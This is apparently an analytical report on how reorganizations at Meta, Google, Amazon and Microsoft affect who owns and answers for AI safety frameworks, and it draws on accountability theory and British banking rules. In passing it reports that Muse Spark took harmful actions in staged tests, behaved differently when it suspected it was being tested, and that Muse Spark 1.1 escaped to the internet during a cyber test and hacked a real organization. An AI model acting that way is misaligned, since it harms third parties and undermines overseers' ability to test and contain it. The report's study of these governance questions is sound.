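Test dates would be much more useful than publication dates. If Google's reports gave the first and last day of testing, the version tested and the unit that ran each test, outsiders could compare several models from before and after the move. Suppose that before the move testers typically finished ten days ahead of a model's first outside release, and that for the next four models they finished one day ahead. That would be strong evidence that reviews had less time to influence the release decision, though the cause could be Google's faster release schedule rather than the move.

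## Meta's reorganizations and the ownership of its safety framework

Meta reorganized its AI research division several times in 2025 but left its published safety framework unchanged. The framework named nobody, so it was harder to tell who was responsible for safety reviews than at Google, where the main uncertainty in 2026 was whether reviewers had enough time and influence.

A framework owner has four main tasks:

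- running the tests, which includes choosing them and getting access to the model
- judging whether the results put the model past a threshold
- calling the meeting at which somebody decides what to do
- updating the text as models and risks change

A company can give these tasks to one person or several, and a reorganization can leave some without an owner. Calling the meeting may be the easiest task to lose, because it is rarely in anyone's job description. Testers may have alarming results, and an executive may be willing to act on them, but nothing happens if nobody brings the two together.

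### From Llama 4 to the job cuts

Meta published its first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, on February 3, 2025. Under version 1.1, which survives in an unofficial copy (Meta, 2025), "a leadership team" decides whether to approve a release. Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms and policies. Critics soon accused Meta of training the models on the tests used to score them. A former Meta AI executive replied that this was "simply not true" (Fortune, 2026).

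The reorganizations began in late May, when Meta split its generative AI staff into a products team under Connor Hayes and an AGI Foundations unit, which built the Llama models, under Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel. On June 30, both teams joined Meta Superintelligence Labs under Wang, who became Chief AI Officer. Meta split the division into four groups on August 19, dissolving AGI Foundations less than three months after creating it.

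In October, Meta cut roughly 600 jobs from the product groups, infrastructure teams and FAIR, but none from TBD Lab. Yann LeCun, the founder of FAIR and Meta's chief AI scientist, announced in November that he would leave to start a company. He had no publicly known role in applying the framework, but his departure removed a prominent scientist who could disagree openly with the new leadership.

The framework's "leadership team" could have meant different people in April, June, July and September. Before the May split, the head of generative AI was an obvious candidate. In June the two heads of AGI Foundations were candidates, and in July Wang was. By September Wang had four groups under him, whose leaders might also have had a say. The framework's wording fitted all these arrangements, so Meta never had to correct it.

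The structure may have changed again in 2026. When Meta launched its next flagship model in April, Fortune (2026) described Zuckerberg as hedging by continuing product-focused AI development while Wang pursued longer-term research. If some product teams now work outside Wang's division, they may use the division's approved models in ways its testers did not consider. Google had a similar problem when the Gemini app team and the model builders were in different organizations.

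### Fewer conversations and fewer manual reviews

In the October memo that promised fewer conversations for each decision, Wang also wrote that each remaining person would be more "load-bearing." Simple arithmetic supports the point about conversations. A group of ten people contains

10 × 9 / 2 = 45

pairs who might need to talk, and a group of seven contains

7 × 6 / 2 = 21.

Cutting 30% of the people removes 53% of the possible conversations. If most of those conversations were about which team owned a piece of work, the company would lose little and gain time.

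The cut removes useful conversations as well as unnecessary ones, and it makes the company more dependent on each remaining employee. If only one tester knows how to draw out a model's knowledge of virology, the biology review depends on that tester staying at the company. Accounts of the cuts break them down by group, so they do not show how many of the 600 people tested models for severe risks.

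In the same week, Meta separately cut jobs in its risk organization, which checked products across the company for compliance with privacy rules and other obligations. Michel Protti, the executive in charge, told staff that Meta was replacing case-by-case manual reviews with a more consistent, automated process. Typically, a product team answers a questionnaire, and software lists the risks and the requirements the team must meet before launch. Meta had said earlier in the year that it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human reviewers for new and complex ones.

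These cuts affect the safety framework only indirectly. Under version 1.1, senior decision-makers gave final approval to judgments about a model's danger through Meta's "AI Risk process," and the current framework still requires a companywide risk review of new launches. A frontier model should count as new and complex, so people would presumably still review it. Automation also helps during a reorganization because a software rule keeps working when a manager leaves. But somebody must still notice when a model creates a risk that the questionnaire does not cover.

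The risk organization was also a different group from Meta's Responsible AI team, which the company had broken up two years earlier.

### The two frameworks compared

Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on April 7, 2026. The new version's change log has no entries between February 3, 2025, and that date, so the first version remained unchanged for 14 months.

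| Subject | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced models | Models likely to exceed Meta's own models or the most advanced ones in a dangerous field, or to match one already found dangerous; also any model trained with at least 10^26 operations |
| Fields of risk | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
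| Who sets the risk level | Unnamed "senior-level decision-makers" | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Who approves a release | "A leadership team" | Chief AI Officer or Director in one clause; Chief AI Officer in another |
| High risk | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical risk | Stop development until adequate safeguards exist | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels |
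| Public reports | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report for each frontier release |
| Updates | Expected, with no deadline | At least every 12 months; the Director prepares them and both officials confirm them |

Version 2 clearly assigns three of the owner's four tasks. The Director carries out the risk assessments and updates the text, and the two officials judge the results together. The Chief AI Officer must also ensure the Director has enough staff, money and computing power. But neither version makes anyone responsible for calling the decision meeting. In both, test findings "might prompt discussions" in a centralized review. The task probably falls to the Director, who is responsible for the whole risk assessment process, but a short clause could have made this certain.

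The two clauses on approving a release do not quite agree. According to the one on deployment decisions, either official may approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. According to the one on accountability, a release needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. Suppose that each official would independently refuse a certain dangerous model 60% of the time. The chance of stopping it would then depend on which rule Meta followed:

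| Rule | Chance of stopping the model |
|---|---|
| Either official can approve it alone | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| The Chief AI Officer decides | 60% |
| Both must approve it | 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84% |

These numbers are invented. The two judgments would also not really be independent, because the Director works for the Chief AI Officer. A Director who thought a model too dangerous might have to persuade a superior who wanted to release it. The framework has no procedure for a disagreement between them.

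The Chief AI Officer also leads the division that builds the models, so Meta has the same conflict of interest as Google. Some oversight comes from outside the division, where an internal governance function periodically reviews how Meta manages risk and the board of directors oversees product and regulatory compliance. Meta was also developing a procedure for employees to report violations of the framework, anonymously if they wished. Every report would go to the governance function, but also to the Chief AI Officer and the Director, which could discourage employees from complaining about either of them.

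### Stricter triggers, softer labels

The changes to the risk thresholds are harder to judge, because Meta made some parts stricter and others more permissive. Under version 1.1, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a disaster scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. Under version 2, a model can reach that level during development if it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning that it is a material factor. A model can be a material factor even when a determined attacker has other options, so this test should catch more models.

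Meta also made one of its cybersecurity scenarios easier to meet. The older scenario was an automated attack on a fully patched corporate network with the best available protection. The newer one involves a network with protection typical of its kind, but the attack must also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

The consequences of crossing a threshold now look milder. According to the change log, the label for critical risk changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations," and the one for high risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." The change at the high level is smaller than it looks, because version 1.1 also called for safeguards that would bring a high-risk model down to moderate, and Meta could presumably have released the model after that.

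Meta weakened its commitments more at the critical level. Under version 1.1, Meta would pause development while it investigated, restrict access to a small number of experts, and not resume until it had found adequate safeguards. Version 2 has no automatic pause. Meta must complete its assessments and validate safeguards before continuing, but the officials who want to continue also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

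The definition of a frontier model may have mattered most. Version 1.1 defined one as a model that exceeded the most advanced models available, although its introduction also mentioned models that matched them. A company that had fallen behind its rivals could have concluded that none of its models qualified. Version 2 covers a model that is likely to be more dangerous than Meta's previous ones, even if a competitor's model is more dangerous.

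Version 2 also requires Meta to withhold some of its safety tests from the teams that train its models, so that those teams cannot tune a model to pass them. Version 1.1 had no such rule. The separation bears on the accusations about Llama 4 and is useful whether or not they were true, but a reorganization could undermine it by putting testers and trainers in the same team.

### How Meta applied the new rules

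Meta published version 2 of its safety framework on April 8, 2026, together with the launch of Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented both the framework and a new kind of safety report that day. The report, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is dated April 28. Since Meta was already describing its contents on April 8, the later date may belong to a revised edition.

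According to this report, the main decision-makers on Muse Spark's risk level were the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, as the framework requires. Legal, policy, risk and compliance staff also took part, and the review ended with a sign-off on the risk level. The report does not identify who gave final approval for the launch, so it is unclear from it which of the framework's two approval clauses Meta used.

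The officials rated Muse Spark without safeguards as high risk for chemical and biological weapons. The model did substantially better than human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta then added safeguards, including refusals and monitoring for persistent misuse, and lowered the rating to moderate. The high first rating is evidence that somebody applied the rules, since a team that only wanted a clean report could have argued for a lower one.

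Some of the results can be compared with limits that the framework gives as examples:

| Test | What the score measures | Example limit | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | Refusals or safe answers to dangerous biology questions | At least 80% | 98.0% |
| MASK | Honesty under pressure | At least 40% | 89.1% |
| Agentic Misalignment | Harmful actions in staged scenarios | At most 50% | 47.7% |

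Muse Spark passed the first two easily but barely passed the third. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0% on the same test, so developers could meet a limit far stricter than 50%. Meta's own staff set the limit, and Meta published it one day before the launch. They may have chosen it without knowing the score, but outsiders cannot check. Meta's next version, Muse Spark 1.1, scored 1.1%, which suggests that a stricter limit would have been practical within a few months.

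The honesty and misalignment scores are also weaker evidence because Muse Spark sometimes recognized that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside testing organization, found that it did so more often than any other model Apollo had examined. In Meta's own study, the model voiced suspicion of a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from internal ones. Meta found that this suspicion had some effect on the model's behavior in three of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous abilities or launch decisions. Publishing these findings was consistent with the new framework, which requires Meta to disclose known problems with its safety tests.

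Meta gave a lighter review to a follow-up version of its model that uses several AI agents to work on a problem. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, from June 2026, testers ran a selected subset of the tests and kept the original risk levels. A lighter review is reasonable when Meta has already tested the underlying model, as long as someone checks whether the additions create new risks.

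### The cybersecurity rating and the July report

In cybersecurity, for example, Meta's testers first give a model relatively simple hacking puzzles. If it solves at least 75% of the puzzles in any category when allowed ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and tests it on realistic attacks. The model keeps that rating if it reliably succeeds at the difficult ones.

Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the puzzles in Cybench, a public set, on the first attempt, so it would probably have solved more than 75% with ten attempts. But it completed none of the attacks in CyScenarioBench, a harder test, and Meta rated its cybersecurity risk as moderate or lower.

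By July, Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the Cybench puzzles on the first attempt. It still scored only 0.5% on CyScenarioBench, but Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) could not rule out high risk before safeguards. Meta was also about to sell access to outside developers, who would have more control over how they used the model. The more cautious rating counts in favor of the new owners, because it obliged Meta to add and test more safeguards before it could sell access.

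The July report came out on the day of the launch, but its account of the decision was much less specific than the April report's. It refers to "oversight and decision-making processes" without mentioning the Chief AI Officer or the Director. The contact also changed, from Summer Yue in April to Nathaniel Li in July. These differences show how quickly public information about ownership can become less detailed, even without an announced reorganization. They don't show that ownership had changed, since the framework still named the same two posts and a contact for questions isn't necessarily a decision-maker.

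On August 5, 2026, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet during a cybersecurity test and hacked a real organization. In a letter to Zuckerberg two days later, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment of the model and the company's rules for authorizing weaker safeguards during tests.

Testers often need to remove a model's safeguards, because a model that refuses every request reveals little about its abilities. This can make the tests hazardous, so whoever is responsible for testing needs authority over the conditions of each test as well as the choice of tests. Meta makes the Director responsible for risk assessment in general, but the framework's instructions on testing do not specify who may authorize a test with weaker safeguards or who must check the containment first.

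### Muse Wonder

Meta released its most capable models so far, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on October 12, 2026, and made Muse Wonder available to developers the same day. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) traces the models to an overhaul of the company's AI work that had begun 14 months earlier, around the time of the August 2025 reorganization.

The models came with a model card covering the framework's three fields of risk. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta could not rule out high risk for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower in every field. It promised a full report with more safety evaluations "soon."

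The framework requires a preparedness report for each frontier release "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment," which does not necessarily mean on the same day. The card shows that Meta had assigned risk levels by the launch, but not whether the full report was late because the tests were unfinished or because Meta needed more time to write it.

| Model | Launch | Safety document | Decision-makers identified |
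|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | Full report dated April 28 | Chief AI Officer and Director, for the risk level |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 9, 2026 | Full report dated July 9 | None |
| Muse Wonder | October 12, 2026 | Model card; full report promised | Not mentioned in Pogorelec's account |

The three launches show no steady improvement or decline. Meta rated each model before or at its launch, and nothing in the documents suggests that it skipped an entire area of risk.

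### Did anyone own the framework in between?

Critics of Meta's reorganizations could argue that its safety framework had no identifiable owner for months. From February 2025 to April 2026, the published text named no person or post. During that time Meta created and dissolved the unit that built its main models, hired a new head of AI and cut hundreds of jobs. If a tester had found a dangerous ability in November 2025, the framework would not have helped them find the person with the authority to act.

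This is true of the public record, but the reorganizations did not cause the omission. Version 1.1 was already vague when Meta published it, almost four months before the May split. Employees may also have known whom to ask. Wang became Chief AI Officer on June 30, 2025, and as head of the division he was a natural choice to own the framework long before version 2 made that official.

Meta's defenders could reply that the gap did no harm, because the company released no new frontier model until its new leaders had written a fuller framework. The release record mostly supports them. Llama 4 came out on April 5, 2025, and Muse Spark came out 368 days later, on April 8, 2026, the date of Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. *Life After Llama* calls Muse Spark Meta's first AI model in a year.

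FAIR had already released a research model for programming, Code World Model, in September 2025 and published its weights. It was much smaller than a flagship model, but Meta tested it in the fields of risk covered by the Frontier AI Framework and published a preparedness report. The testers concluded that it added no frontier risks beyond existing ones. Someone at Meta was therefore still running tests and judging results under the old framework after two of the reorganizations that followed the May split. The October cuts came a month later, so the report cannot show whether they disrupted this work.

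According to the Muse Spark report, Meta also gave early versions to a small percentage of its product users before the official launch. It did so after preliminary safety assessments and with chemical and biological safeguards in place. Meta presents this as following version 2, which came out only one day before the public launch. Version 1.1 was therefore probably still the published framework when at least some of these users got access. Meta may have been following a draft of the new rules, which would have been sensible, but outsiders could not have verified it.

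A safety framework also applies between releases. Under version 1.1, Meta was supposed to monitor a model's abilities during training and stop development if the model reached the critical level. Meta spent about nine months rebuilding its methods and training Muse Spark, so the framework needed an owner during those months even if no launch was near.

The new leaders produced a more complete framework, which covers an additional field of risk, assigns duties to two posts and requires much more detailed reports. But the reorganizations may not fully explain these improvements. California's new law on safety frameworks gave Meta a reason to revise its rules whoever was in charge, and a much more capable model would have required new tests in any case. The leaders also relaxed the rules for critical models just before launching one they rated as high risk. The change log lists the revisions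 but gives almost no reasons for them, although Meta promises in the same document to justify its changes.

On balance, the evidence supports a fairly narrow criticism, which is that Meta depended on internal arrangements outsiders could not see when those arrangements were most likely to change. Meta did not lack testers throughout the gap, and there is no sign that it released a dangerous model because the framework had no owner. The long break between flagship models also made the gap less dangerous. If a model like Muse Spark had been ready in November 2025, an unnamed leadership team would have had to rate and approve it a few weeks after the job cuts.

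Version 2 should make the next reorganization easier to follow because it names specific posts. If Meta abolishes the post of Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk, the framework will be visibly out of date until Meta publishes a new one. Google's phrase "appropriate governance function" would not become outdated in this way. But because Meta's framework names posts rather than individuals, it would not show that a new Director had taken over in the middle of a review.

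## Who answers for a release after a reorganization

If Meta replaced its Director of Alignment and Risk halfway through a model's review and the model later caused harm, outsiders would know which post to ask about, but not which of the two Directors should explain the risk rating. The new Director might also have no record of the old one's doubts.

### What accountability requires

Accountability for a release means having to explain the decision afterwards and bear its consequences. It differs from the right to make the decision and from responsibility for a task, such as running a biology test. One person may have all three, but large companies usually divide them. For example, the Director is responsible for Meta's risk assessments, but Senator Blunt Rochester sent questions about the Muse Spark 1.1 hacking incident to Zuckerberg.

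Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats accountability as a relationship between somebody who must explain and justify their conduct and somebody who can demand the explanation. The questioner, who may be a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament, must be able to ask for more detail and pass judgment, and the person answering must face possible consequences. Publishing information is not enough to meet this definition. For example, a model card describes a model's tests, but nobody has to answer a reader's questions about it.

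Bovens adds that people who expect to face questions adjust their conduct beforehand. This is the main way accountability could make a release safer, since an explanation after a catastrophe comes too late to help the victims. An executive who expects to leave before anyone asks about the release has less reason to be careful.

### The problem of many hands

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) and returned to it in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014). In the 2014 article, responsibility means contributing to an outcome and accountability means having to answer for it. Thompson wants both to fall on the same people. Punishing only the organization does not achieve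 this, because it treats all the members as equally to blame or equally excused.

Thompson also thinks investigators can trace responsibility to individuals more often than they usually assume. People are responsible for an outcome if their actions or omissions helped cause it and they were not acting in ignorance or under compulsion. Describing the outcome narrowly often makes it easier to identify who is responsible. For example, one manager may be responsible for releasing a model without testing the final version, even if no single employee is responsible for an attack that the model made possible.

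Ignorance is a weak excuse for senior people. In Thompson's view, failing to foresee a subordinate's particular mistake does not excuse an executive if mistakes of that kind were likely. By this standard, an executive who has just merged two laboratories should expect that each may leave some tests to the other. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, also rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing, because everyone involved could use it and then nobody would be responsible. An AI executive might similarly say that a rival was about to release an equally dangerous model.

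### How a reorganization can dilute accountability

A reorganization can make the problem of many hands worse in three ways. The simplest is that the person who made the decision leaves. Bovens notes that officials often move on before it is obvious that their ideas have failed, so an organization's conduct reflects "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions." A company cannot demote somebody who no longer works there, and the successor can truthfully say that the decision was made before they took over.

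The effect of turnover can be large. Suppose a harm comes to light one year after a release, and executives stay in a post for an average of T years but are equally likely to leave at any time. The chance that the person who approved the release is still there is

e^(−1/T).

This is 61% if executives stay for an average of two years, and 22% if they stay for an average of eight months. However, executives can remain accountable after leaving a post. A court can still summon them, and Hassabis remained at Google as chair after giving up daily control of the research division.

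A reorganization can also spread a decision over several bodies that each see only part of the evidence. Suppose that before any review, a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Three review bodies then each find a different warning sign, and each sign is four times as likely to appear in a dangerous model as in a safe one. A body that knows only about its own sign would put the danger at

4 / (4 + 19) ≈ 17%.

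Anyone who knew about all three signs would put it at

64 / (64 + 19) ≈ 77%,

provided that the signs are independent. Each body could reasonably let the model through, although together they had strong evidence against it.

Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The case of the three review bodies is close to a void unless somebody had the job of combining their findings. A merger could create that job or remove the only person who had been doing it informally.

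After a reorganization, the new head of a research division may not receive the full record behind a release. They may see that a model tested "below threshold" without learning that the testers disagreed about the result, or that the previous head accepted it only on condition of further tests. The new head then cannot explain the release, and the further tests may never happen.

### The case for one accountable executive

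When Pichai moved Google's responsibility teams in 2024, he promised "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level." The argument for consolidation is strongest when two rival laboratories contribute to the same product. If the product does harm, the head of each laboratory can blame the other's component, and outsiders have to settle that dispute before anyone explains the decision to release it. Two organizations shared responsibility for the Gemini app in this way when it failed in early 2024. A single executive in charge of both laboratories cannot use this defense. Everyone knows to question that executive, who is aware of this when deciding whether to approve a release.

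Bovens uses the term hierarchical accountability for an arrangement in which the head of an organization answers to the outside world for everyone, then holds subordinates to account internally. Most public organizations officially work this way. Outsiders do not need to understand the internal structure, so they can still find the right person after almost any reorganization below the top. Thompson gives some evidence that clear overall authority helps. Several American agencies shared oversight of offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but none was in charge overall, and Thompson thinks this probably contributed to the disaster.

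But Thompson also draws a lesson about conflicting duties from the same case. The main drilling regulator had to promote the industry as well as police it, and the government later split the agency into three parts to separate these jobs. An AI research division that both builds models and reviews them has a similar conflict. Even if everyone knows who heads the division, that person may be badly placed to judge a release.

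Leaders can also "accept full responsibility" while facing few consequences. Thompson describes this as a ritual that tends to stop people from looking for other contributors. Putting one person in charge therefore improves accountability only if somebody can impose consequences on that person and keeps asking who did what.

Pichai's 2024 changes only partly fit his claim. He named leaders for Google Research and for a new devices group, but none for the responsibility teams, which he split between Google DeepMind and the central Trust and Safety team. This may have made duties clearer within each department, but if a harm arose from both a model and the product built on it, each department could still have blamed the other.

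### Amazon and Microsoft

In December 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced a new organization that would put AI models, chips and quantum computing under one executive. Peter DeSantis would run it and report directly to Jassy, according to Nusca (2025), in *Amazon shakes up its AI leadership*. Rohit Prasad, who had led Amazon's AGI team since 2023, would leave at the end of the year. That team builds the Nova models, and Bloomberg reported that it is also responsible for the models behind the Alexa voice assistant.

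Amazon's new structure should make some failures easier to explain. If a model is late because the chips were not ready, DeSantis cannot blame a separate chip division. But the change did little to clarify who should answer for a harmful model, because Amazon was not merging two rival model laboratories and the Nova team already had a single leader.

Prasad's departure probably mattered more. The public announcement came only two weeks before the end of the year, after which DeSantis would have to explain decisions about models that Amazon had developed under Prasad. GeekWire reports that DeSantis had been at Amazon for 27 years, but Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025) notes that he had overseen the teams that design its cloud infrastructure. He would have needed good records or help from people who were there when the decisions were made.

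There was some continuity. Pieter Abbeel, who had joined Amazon the year before, took over frontier model research while keeping his work in robotics. Prasad may also have started handing over long before the announcement. A new head also has less reason to defend a predecessor's mistakes.

Microsoft combined some duties and separated others. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman to lead Copilot, as chief executive Satya Nadella (2024) announced in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*. Neowin's *Microsoft reshuffles Copilot leadership as it doubles down on its superintelligence mission* describes his division, Microsoft AI, as newly formed at the time. Two years later Microsoft narrowed his role to frontier models, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft revamps Copilot structure, elevating former Snap exec*. Jacob Andreou took charge of Copilot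 for both consumers and businesses, and he and Suleyman each reported to Nadella.

Combining two separate Copilot efforts under one head should make it easier to find out who made a bad design decision. But a harmful answer from Copilot can come from the model, the software platform, the app or the way they work together. Nadella and Suleyman divided these parts among five executives, with only Nadella in charge of everything. Two of the five led Copilot's design and its models, while Ryan Roslansky, Perry Clarke and Charles Lamanna led the platform and the Microsoft 365 apps.

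Andreou also kept a "dotted line" (a secondary reporting relationship) to Suleyman, who planned to stay involved in much of Microsoft AI's daily work. Suleyman could therefore influence product decisions that Andreou would have to explain. The five executives formed a Copilot leadership team, where they could combine what they knew about a product but also spread the blame among themselves.

The structure soon changed again. By June 2026, Andreou oversaw 11,000 people, according to *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* (Constantin, 2026). In August, *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) described Ali Farhadi as the leader of the Superintelligence team, a post that may be subordinate to Suleyman's. On October 1, less than seven months after Microsoft named the five leaders, *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership* (Millward, 2026) reported that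 Roslansky was leaving and that two executives would now report to Lamanna and another to Andreou.

Anyone investigating a Copilot release from that spring would need to know about all these changes. Roslansky's exit was at least gradual, since he planned to advise Nadella until the end of the year and could answer questions until then. Amazon and Microsoft may have settled in other documents who answers for a release.

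Neither case refutes Pichai's view. Amazon's new structure gives outsiders an obvious person to ask, but its old one did too. When Microsoft consolidated Copilot under one head, it also separated the product from the models, so that person did not answer for everything that could go wrong with Copilot.

### One model under three heads

An invented case shows what an investigator would need. In March, testers in a research division run by Adams examine a new model. The model scores just below the company's threshold on a biology test, and one tester notes that half the runs used an older version. In April the company merges the division with another and puts Brooks in charge. Staff shorten the test report to one page and leave out the tester's note. Brooks approves the release in May, and Clark takes over in July. In October outside researchers discover that the model gives novices real help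 in making a pathogen.

The board, regulators and reporters will question Clark first. Clark can answer for how quickly the company restricts the model, and for not asking about unresolved problems when taking the job. But Clark did not approve the release and cannot justify it. If Clark accepts full responsibility and the questions stop, nobody will find out why the note disappeared.

Brooks has to explain the approval. Relying on the one-page report is a partial excuse, but a weak one so soon after a merger, when Brooks should have expected gaps and asked which version the testers had used. Adams has to explain the test, including the use of an outdated version, but not the decision to release. If Adams and Brooks have left the company, the board has little power to make either of them answer.

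The executive who ordered the merger may be the best person to ask about the missing note, because that executive decided, or failed to decide, how test files and open questions would pass from Adams to Brooks. Thompson calls this responsibility for the design of an organization. He proposes appointing particular people to monitor the structure and recommend corrections, so it is clear who is to blame if they neglect the job. They would need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organization best usually work in it.

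| Question | Person to ask | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Was the test good enough? | Adams | Full report, with dates, the versions tested and the testers' doubts |
| Why did the company approve the release? | Brooks | The papers Brooks saw, any objections and the reasons for approval |
| Why did the note not reach Brooks? | The executive who ordered the merger | A plan for transferring files, duties and open questions |
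| Did the company respond quickly enough? | Clark | Dated reports of the harm and of each action taken |

A model card would usually cover only part of the question about the test. Different questioners would also want different things, which Bovens calls the "problem of many eyes." A court might ask whether anyone was negligent, while a board might ask whether staff followed the company's procedures. A record of the reasons as well as the results could serve both.

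If Adams had stayed in charge from March to October, one person could have answered most of these questions. Consolidating authority without that continuity would not have had the same effect, because Brooks had sole charge of the merged division and never saw the note.

### The Senior Managers Regime in British finance

British financial regulators use the Senior Managers and Certification Regime to record who is in charge of what as people and duties change. The regime began in 2016, after the financial crisis had damaged confidence in the oversight of banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run it.

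Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities listing the areas they are in charge of. A management responsibilities map shows how the whole firm divides these duties, which makes gaps and overlaps easier to see. The rules on maps and handovers in the FCA's *SYSC 25 Senior managers and certification regime* apply to banks, many insurers and other firms subject to enhanced requirements.

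When a manager takes over a post, the firm should arrange an orderly transition. Under the FCA's *SYSC 25.9 Handover procedures and material*, it should take reasonable steps to have the predecessor pass on whatever they could be expected to know and consider relevant, including their opinions. The predecessor can put this in a handover certificate, though the FCA accepts that a certificate will sometimes be impractical. Asking for opinions is useful because formal reports often leave them out. At the invented AI company, Adams's handover to Brooks could have included the tester's concern about the older version.

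Firms must keep their statements and maps up to date "at all times," according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2026), but since April 2026 they have had up to six months after a significant change to send the PRA new versions. If there are several changes in that period, they need to send only the latest version. The PRA might therefore never receive a map of an arrangement that lasted three months, which is longer than Meta's AGI Foundations unit existed. An investigator could still reconstruct the arrangement if the firm had saved its old maps.

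The regime also lets a firm temporarily fill an unexpected vacancy with someone the regulators have not approved, but the firm must apply for approval of a manager within 12 weeks. Several firms wanted longer, typically 24 to 26 weeks, but the PRA refused because unfilled roles could leave gaps in accountability. Temporary managers must now follow the same conduct rules as permanent ones. When the PRA judges whether a manager took reasonable steps to prevent a problem, it considers how long that person had been in the post, so Clark would have a better defense in July than in October.

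People who work for a regulated firm's parent company also count as senior managers if they have significant influence over how the firm is run. An AI version of this rule could cover a parent company executive who pushes a research division to release a model but has no official part in the decision.

### Evidence on the regime and complaints about it

The main evidence comes from the PRA's own evaluation, the Bank of England's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the PRA found that the regime had made it easier for firms and the PRA to hold individuals to account. About 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behavior.

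That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the PRA surveyed 120 firms, fewer than 10% of the 1,500 it regulates. Firms also have reason to answer favorably when their regulator asks whether the rules are working, and their perception that behavior has improved doesn't show that failures have fallen. Penalties are a poor measure too because, according to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020), the PRA sees the regime mainly as a tool for supervision and cases take a long time to bring.

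The regime has drawbacks besides paperwork. DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* reports that the PRA identified a lack of diversity in recruitment as one of the unintended consequences. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that several firms later told the Treasury the regime deterred candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. This could be a serious problem for AI companies, which compete internationally for a small number of senior researchers.

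Firms also complained about having to certify thousands of less senior employees every year, and some said the certificates had become a formality. They objected to revising statements of responsibilities for temporary delegations, interim cover and changes in reporting lines. An AI company that reorganized several times a year would face the same burden. However, an investigator might need to know about a changed reporting line, as Google's plan to move its responsibility team shows.

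In April 2026 the government and the two regulators confirmed that they aimed to halve the regime's burden. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) lists a first set of changes, most of which took effect on April 24. The government also intends to repeal the detailed legal requirements for statements of responsibilities and let the regulators write their own. This will require an act of Parliament. Most respondents to the government's consultation supported the plan, but some warned that without the legal requirements, inconsistent governance inside firms could dilute responsibilities.

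Part of the burden came from slow administration, which the regulators can fix without weakening accountability. The PRA cut its median decision time for senior manager cases from 62 days to 28 in about a year. By April 2026 the FCA was deciding 94.7% of applications within two months.

An AI company could adopt the most useful documents without submitting its appointments for approval. A statement could identify who answers for each release, and a map could show whether two executives both think they own a decision, or neither does. A handover note from a departing Director at Meta could list every model under review, with unresolved doubts and any conditions attached to earlier approvals. The company would also have to give someone, such as a board committee, the power to demand these records and question the people named in them. British banks already answer to a regulator with that power.

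## Whether safety frameworks bind through a reorganization

British banks keep their maps of responsibilities current because a regulator can demand to see them. An AI company's safety framework may also assign duties to committees and executives. Whether those assignments bind the company after a reorganization depends on what kind of commitment the framework is.

### Four kinds of commitment

A framework can bind a company in four senses:

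- A public promise binds it through reputation, so the cost of breaking it is criticism.
- An internal rule binds employees until management changes it.
- A legal duty binds the company itself, and a court can penalize it for a breach.
- A regulator's condition is a term that the company accepts in return for permission, or for an official's agreement not to oppose it in court.

| Kind of commitment | The company dissolves a body named in the framework | The research division moves within the company | Another company absorbs the developer |
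|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Critics can point to the broken promise | The promise stands but may lose the people who kept it | The new owner may disown it |
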